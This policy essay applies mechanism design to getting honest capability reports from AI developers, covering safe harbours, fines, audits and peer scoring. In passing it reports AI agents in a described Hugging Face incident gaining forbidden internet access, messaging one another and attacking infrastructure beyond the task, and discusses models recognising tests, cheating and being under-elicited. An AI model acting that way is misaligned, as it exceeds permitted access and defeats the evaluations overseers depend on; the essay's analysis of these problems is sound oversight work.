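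A safe harbour gives developers lighter duties or legal protection in return for reporting. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is a partial safe harbour. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. It also says it will focus on whether signatories follow the code and won't necessarily treat early gaps as breaches. Developers that don't sign must explain how their own measures satisfy the EU AI Act, and may face more requests for information and for access to their models.

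A safe harbour is worth the difference in cost between the ordinary rules and the lighter ones. If the ordinary duties cost a developer $60 million and the duties under the code cost $45 million, signing is worth $15 million. If lawmakers cut the cost of the ordinary duties to $40 million, nobody would sign the same code. Protection from California's maximum fine of $1 million would also be worth little to a large developer.

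Signatories to the EU's code can withdraw at any time, which makes the participation constraint harder to meet. In the electricity example, a household commits to ten events before it knows when they will be. Suppose a developer's next model has an 80% chance of being harmless and a 20% chance of being dangerous. Belonging to a scheme is worth $20 million to the developer if the model is harmless and costs it $60 million if the model is dangerous. Membership is worth $4 million on average, so the developer would sign a binding agreement. If it can leave after testing the model, it will stay only if the model is harmless, and the regulator will not get a report on a dangerous model, which is the one it most wanted. This matters less in the EU, where the Act still applies to a developer that leaves the code.

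### Why the strongest developer is the hardest to attract

Suppose customers trust members of a voluntary scheme more, which brings each member $20 million in extra sales. Membership costs $5 million in paperwork and leads to restrictions that cost 10% of what the model earns. A developer whose model earns $50 million gains $10 million by joining, but one whose model earns $1 billion loses $85 million. The second developer may also not get the full $20 million in extra sales, because customers who need the most capable model will buy it anyway.

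The households that value power most are also the hardest to recruit, but an aggregator can manage without them because a kilowatt-hour saved by any other household is just as useful. But a regulator can't replace a report on the most dangerous model with nine reports on harmless ones. It would have to offer the strongest developer at least another $85 million, and if it couldn't tell in advance which developer that was, it would have to offer all of them the same.

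### When a fine keeps honest developers out

Suppose joining is worth $20 million to an honest developer before it considers the risk of a wrongful fine. If it faces a 5% chance of a wrongful $500 million fine, the expected cost is $25 million, so it stays out.

The regulator may not be able to solve this by lowering the fine. Suppose a developer with a dangerous model could gain another $100 million by joining and lying about it, and the regulator catches 25% of liars. The deterrence condition in the previous section then requires a fine of at least $500 million. But this developer does best by joining and lying if the fine is below $480 million, and by staying out if it is above that, so no fine makes it join and report honestly.

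Write V for the value of joining, G for the gain from lying, *p* for the chance of catching a liar and *q* for the chance of fining an honest developer. The fine has to be at least G/(*p* − *q*) to deter lying and at most V/*q* to keep honest developers in. Both are possible only if

*p*/*q* ≥ 1 + G/V.

This condition doesn't depend on the size of the fine. In the example, the regulator would have to be at least six times as likely to fine a liar as an honest developer, but it is only five times as likely. The table shows the effect of changing one thing at a time. In every row except the second, the fine is the smallest that deters lying.

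| Change | Fine | Expected cost of wrongful fines | Honest developer's gain from joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $500 million | $25 million | −$5 million |
| Double the fine | $1 billion | $50 million | −$30 million |
| Catch 45% of liars | $250 million | $12.5 million | $7.5 million |
| Cut wrongful fines to 1% | $417 million | $4.2 million | $15.8 million |

Catching more liars lets the regulator charge a smaller fine, which makes joining less risky for honest developers. Reducing false findings protects honest developers directly and also slightly lowers the necessary fine, because it makes honesty more profitable compared with lying. The auditors in the sandbagging game fell far short of a ratio of six, although the game was too small to give reliable rates.

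The regulator can also raise V by using a contract that Singh and colleagues mention. Each provider starts with a credit and then pays penalties that depend on its test results. A provider that doesn't meet the standard expects to lose more than the credit, so it stays out. In the example above, a credit of just over $5 million would be enough to attract honest developers despite the $500 million fine.

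### Who signed, and who stayed out

Most of the leading Western developers have signed the EU's code. The European Commission lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. According to TechInformed, no Chinese companies were among the first to sign, and the Commission's list doesn't seem to include any either.

xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, as Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) reported. It called other parts of the Act and the code "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and their copyright provisions "an over-reach", according to Legal60's *Elon Musk’s xAI to sign European Union’s safety and security code*. So xAI accepted the chapter that deals with dangerous capabilities and objected to the rest.

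Meta refused to sign any part of the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the code created legal uncertainties and included measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Euronews, 2025). This is an objection to the burden of joining, and Meta may have judged that explaining its own measures to the Commission would be less burdensome. But its stated reasons don't rule out a worry about what its reports would reveal, because a company with that worry would be unlikely to say so.

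No law backed the Paris Call of November 9, 2026. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed, but Google, Meta, the United States and China did not. None of those last four seems to have given a public reason. Published lists of the other signatories differ, perhaps because the declaration remained open to new ones. Anadolu Agency's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* reported that it was open, citing a Canadian government statement.

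The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) commits developers to disclosing their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. It requires them to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with their existing arrangements. Anthropic and OpenAI already had outside evaluators or were about to, so this promise added little to what they were already doing or planning.

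Six weeks earlier, Google and Meta had signed another voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which asks developers to have an independent outside auditor check their controls and a board committee oversee the results. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it too. The accord creates no regulatory requirements, but President Trump described it as morally binding.

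It therefore seems unlikely that Google and Meta stayed out of the Paris Call because they reject outside auditing in principle. One guess is that they objected to other parts of it, such as the commitment to comply strictly with safety standards set or recognised by national authorities. Another is that they found the White House harder to refuse than the French president, especially after the US government had forced Anthropic to switch off two models.

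Anthropic and OpenAI signed all three texts, which doesn't fit the prediction that the strongest developers will stay out. But none of the texts is a proper test of it. A developer that refuses the EU's code is still bound by the Act, and the other two texts impose no penalties and don't restrict a model because of what its developer reports. A voluntary scheme that did restrict strong models might attract very different members.

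### Who would pay

Electricity programmes pay customers with the money saved by buying less power. Suppose electricity from the last available generator costs a utility $2 per kilowatt-hour on a hot afternoon. If the utility instead pays customers to use a kilowatt-hour less, it saves the $2 but loses 15 cents in sales. In the simulations of Muthirayan and colleagues, a kilowatt-hour of reduction costs 84 cents, which would leave $1.01 for the utility and its other customers.

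An honest report about an AI model doesn't reduce anyone's bill in this way. Suppose it lets a regulator lower the chance of a $100 billion disaster by 1 in 2,000. The report is then worth $50 million to the public, which would justify paying the $30 million needed to close the gap in the earlier example. But the savings from a disaster that didn't happen don't appear in any government budget. They are also hard to estimate, because nobody can observe how likely the disaster would have been without the report, so the baseline problem affects the source of the money too.

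The Paris Call says that "clear incentives" can encourage safety, but doesn't say what they would be or who would fund them. Fines would be an unreliable source of funding, because the better they deter lying, the less money they bring in. In the electricity mechanism, the aggregator collects no penalties if everyone is honest.

A levy on developers seems more promising. If their combined revenue were $100 billion a year, a levy of 0.1% would raise $100 million, enough for three rewards of $30 million. It would have to be compulsory, since developers could opt out of a voluntary one. A government that can impose a levy could also require the reports. But it can check a company's revenue much more easily than its models' capabilities, so it might still need rewards to get honest answers.

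Rewards other than cash also place a burden on someone. Legal protection costs the government little because the people harmed by a model bear their own losses if they can no longer sue. A faster review requires more staff or less careful checking.

A more basic objection is that developers shouldn't be paid to disclose hazards they created. An electricity customer is entitled to use the power it pays for, and the programme buys some of that power back. A developer has no similar right to keep a dangerous capability secret, so a reward pays it for something it already owes the public. People who make this objection would rather require disclosure and punish concealment.

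A legal duty to disclose is the better policy where it works. But if a regulator can't detect concealment, or has no power over the country the developer is in, that duty may produce no information, and the regulator must either pay for it or go without. Funding the payments through a levy would at least make the industry pay instead of taxpayers. The regulator could also limit the reward to what the developer loses by disclosing, so that nobody profits from having built something dangerous.

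That limit is hard to apply when developers' losses differ, because a standard reward overpays those with little to lose. A developer that would lose $10 million by disclosing could spend $5 million training a harmless model to hack, collect a $30 million reward and come out $15 million ahead. Electricity customers did something similar when they turned on stadium lights in the daytime to earn a larger rebate. The regulator could refuse to pay for capabilities that a developer created to collect the reward, but it would have to work out why the developer had trained the model to have them.

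## How a capability differs from a consumption profile

Rewards and fines can persuade a developer to report what it knows about its model, but they can't give it knowledge it doesn't have. The meter shows a household within a day or so whether it misjudged its electricity use, but a developer that misjudges what its model can do may not find out for months, and perhaps only because someone else got the model to perform better.

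### When an honest report is wrong

A model's test score depends on how the tester words the task and on what tools and how much computing power the model can use. Elicitation is the work of getting a model's best performance. Poor elicitation makes a model look weaker than it is, even if nobody intends that.

OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 and described its cybersecurity abilities as comparable to those of its predecessors. Irregular, which tested the model for OpenAI, found it smarter than earlier models but not a dependable tool for attacks. XBOW sells an agent that attacks clients' systems to find weaknesses. When the company put GPT-5 into that agent, its performance doubled, according to de Moor and Ziegler's *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5’s Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance* (2025). XBOW had a product to promote, but its result doesn't contradict OpenAI's, because the model on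 its own performed as OpenAI had described.

*AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* reports that Anthropic got a score of 0.21 from Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 from its successor, Sonnet 3.7, on part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. METR had already got 0.51 from Sonnet 3.6, so the difference between testers was ten times the difference between models.

Models also show more capability when they have larger computing budgets. The UK AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability* measures cyber tasks by how long a skilled person would need for them. The best models could do tasks of about 2 hours with 80% reliability when given 2.5 million tokens per task, and tasks of 14 hours when given 50 million. In one simulated network attack, which would take an expert about 20 hours, no model succeeded with fewer than 30 million tokens. Newer models gain more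 from a larger budget, so a fixed budget understates their abilities by more. The effect varies by subject, and on a set of health questions every model's performance levelled off within its usual budget.

Better tools may matter less as models get stronger. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) found that on machine-learning engineering tasks, weaker models benefited from an elaborate system for searching through possible solutions, while stronger models did at least as well with a simple one. If that holds more widely, testers' budgets will become a bigger source of error than their tools.

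The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is a less clear case. OpenAI had reported that GPT-5.6 Sol found bugs in two web browsers but didn't produce a complete working attack under the conditions tested. It had also warned that benchmarks can't cover every way of using a model. An unreleased model did most of the hacking, so the incident doesn't show that the report on Sol was wrong. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) argues that several published tests had already pointed to this level of ability in frontier models. Someone who had read all of those tests would have been less surprised by the break-in than someone who had read only OpenAI's report.

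### Telling error from deceit

Let *c* be what a model can do with good elicitation, *k* the best result the developer has obtained, and *r* what the developer reports. If *r* = *k* but *k* is less than *c*, the developer has made an honest mistake. If *r* is less than *k*, it has hidden something. A regulator can check for concealment by comparing the report with the developer's records, without knowing *c*. No published rule seems to make this distinction, so what follows is an inference.

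The developer would have to log the tools and computing budget it used for every test, including tests it ran for advertising. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes a similar record of the circumstances of an audit. If a developer gave its model good tools for a sales benchmark and poor ones for the regulator's test, that would be strong evidence of deceit. Public reports often won't be detailed enough for this comparison. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), which covers tests of chemical and biological risks, calls for more transparency where reporting remains limited.

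A rule that punishes only concealment would reward developers for not finding out what their models can do. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30% chance that its model has a dangerous ability that its usual tests miss. Another $2 million of testing would reveal the ability if it exists, and the resulting duties would cost $30 million. The extra testing therefore costs the developer 2 + 0.3 × 30 = $11 million on average, which it can avoid without lying by skipping the tests.

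The regulator could instead fine every developer whose report turns out to be too low. If outsiders discover half of all missed abilities, the fine must be at least 11/(0.3 × 0.5), or about $73 million, to make the extra testing worthwhile. But this rule would also punish developers that tested carefully and still missed something. A better rule would fine developers for skipping required tests. The regulator can see from the records whether a developer ran them, so if it checks everyone, a fine just above $11 million is enough.

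The required tests would need a large enough computing budget. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether more computing still lets a model do harder tasks. The tests would also need a rule for refusals, because a model may decline a dangerous task that it could do. OpenAI counts such refusals as successes on some biological tests, which gives a cautious upper estimate. *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on that model's system card, suggests that a few of the large gains probably came from this adjustment.

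A rule also has to define which abilities count as ones the model already had. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) treats further training as elicitation if it only increases the reliability of behaviour the model could already produce, and as creation if it extends the range of behaviour the model can produce. If a customer trains a model to do something new, the developer's original report was still correct. But the type of training doesn't determine whether elicitation or creation has happened, so some disputes would be hard to resolve.

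It can also be unclear what a company knew. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), in late May an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another and gaining forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know how significant this was. A regulator could require companies to pass such findings to whoever signs the capability report, and to correct the report within a fixed time. Otherwise, a company could file an inaccurate report without lying by keeping its testers and report writers apart.

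### Models that recognise a test

A refrigerator draws the same power whether or not someone is metering it. Volkswagen's diesel cars behaved differently during emissions tests because engineers had programmed them to. An AI model may learn to recognise tests and behave differently during them without anyone at the company intending it, so even a developer that tests thoroughly and reports everything may be wrong about what the model can do.

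*Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (Kumarage, Bauer and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models in more than 1,000 scenarios designed to bring out behaviour such as deception and cheating on evaluations. The rate of risky behaviour ranged from 14% to 73%, and it fell sharply between some generations of models. The newer models may be safer, or they may be better at recognising tests, and the results can't show which. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly cautions that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish reliability and that readers should consider it alongside evidence that the model recognises evaluations.

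Some agents in the Hugging Face incident had read the benchmark's paper and code, and concluded that the grader would check how they found the answer as well as the answer itself. Many agents kept attacking Hugging Face for days after they had the answer. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check their method, so the extra hacking didn't improve their score. In a later evaluation, running the model with ChatGPT's instructions and software cut its tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. A test under one set of conditions may therefore be a poor guide to behaviour under another.

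One remedy is to make tests look like ordinary work. Bergemann and colleagues note that a designer can use a system's uncertainty about whether it is in a test to discipline its behaviour. Suppose a model gains one point by misbehaving in real use and loses L points by misbehaving in a test. If a tenth of its tasks are tests and it can't tell which, it behaves well when

0.1 × L ≥ 0.9 × 1,

so L has to be at least 9. Random calls keep households honest about their baselines in much the same way.

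Now suppose the model detects a clue that appears in 90% of tests and 10% of real tasks. When the clue is absent, the chance that the task is a test falls to about 1.2%, and L has to be at least 81. Making tests more realistic would therefore help more than a moderately larger penalty. These numbers are invented, and a model that doesn't weigh gains and losses like this might not respond to either change.

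### Why errors about models don't average out

Suppose an aggregator expects each of 100 households to use 5 kilowatt-hours, with a typical error of 2 kilowatt-hours per household. If the errors are independent, the expected total is 500 and its typical error is

2 × √100 = 20 kilowatt-hours.

An error of 40% for one household becomes an error of 4% for the group. Averaging reduces the error less when a heatwave affects everyone, because the households' errors are then correlated. If the correlation between any two households' errors is 0.1, the error in the total rises to about 66 kilowatt-hours, or 13%, which is still much lower than the 40% for a single household.

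The aggregator needs only the total, so it benefits from averaging, and its forecast becomes more reliable as households are added. A regulator needs to know whether any particular model is dangerous, and an overestimate for one model doesn't make up for an underestimate for another. If each of 100 reports has an independent 1% chance of missing a dangerous ability, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. That chance rises as more models are added. If developers all use the same inadequate test, their errors will also tend to go in the same direction.

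Capabilities have no common unit, although training compute does. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) classifies all three GPT-5.6 models as "High" capability in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, but below that level in AI self-improvement. Adding these ratings together would be meaningless. Dave and colleagues represent capability in their simulation as six numbers, and each benchmark weights them differently. The weights can determine which model looks stronger. If one model scores 80 in coding and 40 in reasoning, and another scores 50 and 60, the first wins when coding counts for 70% and the second wins when it counts for 30%.

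Time horizons come closest to a common unit. They measure a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete, based on how long a person would need. But they depend on the computing budget and become very uncertain for the strongest models. In June 2026 METR (2026) estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. The upper end is more than five years of full-time work. METR had discarded the attempts in which the model cheated, which left no data for several long tasks, and it didn't consider the figure robust. AISI has a similar problem because some recent models almost always succeed on the longest tasks in its narrow cyber suite, which take up to 12 hours.

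Several models or agents can also do more together than you would expect from their separate scores. At Hugging Face, agents working on different tasks shared discoveries and divided up the work, which OpenAI says made them able to do much more than any one agent could. Household electricity savings just add up, so two households that each save 5 kilowatt-hours save 10 in total.

The most practical approach is probably to set a separate limit for each dangerous ability and base a developer's duties on which limits its model exceeds, so that a good score in one area can't cancel out a dangerous one in another. Each report should also show how performance changes with the computing budget, as *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends, and cover teams of agents if customers will use them. The regulator would lose the convenience of a single number and would have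 to decide how serious each kind of danger is.

### Harm that falls on outsiders

The VCG mechanism pays each electricity customer the amount its cuts in consumption save everyone else. The operator can calculate this amount because everyone whose costs matter for the decision has submitted a bid or, like the owner of a generator, has a price. A similar mechanism for AI would charge a developer for the harm its release is expected to do to others. That charge couldn't be calculated from bids, because the people at risk don't submit any.

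Suppose releasing a model is worth $200 million to its developer and customers, but the model could cause a disaster costing $100 billion. If the chance of a disaster is 1 in 1,000, the expected harm is $100 million, and the release does more good than harm. If the chance is 1 in 250, the expected harm is $400 million, and the developer should not release the model. Well-informed people could easily disagree about the chance by a factor of four. An honest capability report may not settle their disagreement, because the chance also depends on who will use the model and how well others can defend themselves.

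Electricity has external costs too, and blackouts are the closest comparison. Regulators estimate the cost of lost power from surveys and from what businesses spend to protect themselves, and blackouts happen often enough to check those estimates. In the Ketchup Caddy case, the market monitor could rerun old auctions to estimate the harm to other suppliers, but nobody can rerun a year to see whether a disaster would have happened without a particular AI model.

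The electricity mechanisms often achieve honest reporting and efficiency together. With AI releases, a regulator might still be able to make honesty profitable, since that depends on what the developer gains and loses. But it can't calculate which releases are efficient without making its own estimate of the harm to outsiders.

It could publish such a figure and apply it to every developer, which would make its decisions consistent and predictable, though the figure would be largely a political judgement. Alternatively, it could set a fixed condition, such as a minimum strength of safeguards for any model above a certain level of hacking ability. A fixed condition will sometimes block a release that would have done more good than harm. But it seems safer when the possible harm is very large and estimates of its likelihood vary widely, because too low a price would allow the release and the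 developer couldn't pay for the damage afterwards.

### Comparing developers with one another

When a regulator can't see a company's true type, it can compare the company with others, as demand-response programmes compare customers with control groups. Regulators of local monopolies, such as water companies, can use a related method called yardstick competition. They base each company's prices partly on other companies' costs, so a company gains little by exaggerating its own costs.

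An AI regulator could predict how a model should perform from rival models trained with similar amounts of compute, and investigate any that fell far below the prediction. This check might expose a developer whose report was implausibly low, but it would miss a leading developer that hid its lead. Suppose four models score about 60 on a hacking test, and a fifth could score 90 but its developer deliberately holds it to 62. The fifth would look slightly better than average, even though it is the model the regulator most needs to know about.

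Peer scoring evaluates each system's report using other systems' reports. In an example from Bergemann and colleagues, two AI systems each receive a private signal. Half the time, both signals are high. Otherwise, one is high and the other low. A system with a high signal therefore believes there is a two-thirds chance that the other signal is high, while a system with a low signal is certain that the other is high. Each report thus implies a belief about the other system's signal, and the designer scores the report by how well that belief predicts the other system's report.

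| Own report | Score if the other reports "high" | Score if the other reports "low" |
|---|---|---|
| High | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| Low | 1 | −1 |

If the other system is honest, a system with a high signal expects 5/9 from telling the truth and 1/3 from lying. With a low signal, it expects 1 from telling the truth and 7/9 from lying. Honesty therefore adds 2/9 in either case, even though nobody checks the signals. Both systems would prefer to take a "high" action whatever their signals, but the human wants this only when both signals are high. The designer gets exactly what the human wants by cancelling that preference and setting an unlimited penalty for any other action.

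The general result is that if different types hold different beliefs about the others, the designer can bring about any outcome the systems can carry out. Bergemann and colleagues compare this to a 1988 result by Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean, who showed that a seller can use correlations between bidders' private information to extract all the gains from an auction. They also cite experiments by Qiu and colleagues (2026), in which training on peer scores recovered most of the accuracy language models had lost through deceptive training.

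Suppose two developers both have strong models half the time. The rest of the time, only one does, and each is equally likely to be the one with the weak model. A developer with a strong model gains $30 million by reporting a weak one, but the regulator fines both developers $90 million each if both report weak models. If both are honest, they are never fined, because at least one always has a strong model. A developer that hides a strong model has a one-third chance of facing an honest rival with a weak one, so its expected fine is $30 million, the same as its gain. A slightly larger fine would make honesty the better choice, without an audit.

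This is an inference from the theory, and it would be a dangerous rule in practice. If the regulator was wrong and both models really were weak, each developer would be fined $90 million for telling the truth. If a developer with a strong model put the chance that its rival was weak at a quarter rather than a third, it would expect to pay only $22.5 million and would lie. The fines also have to be enormous when types hold similar beliefs. In the general scheme, a lie costs a participant the sum of the squared differences between the two types' beliefs, multiplied by the stakes. If the types put the chance that their rival is strong at 66% and 68%, deterring a gain of $30 million requires stakes of $37.5 billion. A designer can set stakes that high for AI systems in training, but not for companies.

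Collusion defeats the scheme more easily. If the two developers talk and learn that both have strong models, one can report a weak model with no risk of a fine, and they can share the $30 million. The same problem would arise in yardstick competition if every developer agreed to score low. Thousands of households would struggle to collude, but a handful of AI companies could arrange it in one meeting. Rivalry makes an agreement harder to keep, but it could also lead a rich developer with a strong model to accept a $90 million fine in order to impose the same fine on a smaller competitor.

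Companies can also test each other's released models and tell the regulator what they find. Amazon's warning about Fable 5 led to the export controls of June 2026, although the warning concerned safeguards and not a hidden ability. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive argued to officials that the weakness was narrow. A source familiar with the company said Anthropic got 90 minutes to withdraw the model. That is very little time to settle a technical dispute between two companies with interests of their own. A regulator would do better to treat reports from rivals, and comparisons between them, as reasons to audit a developer, and to base fines only on what the audit finds.
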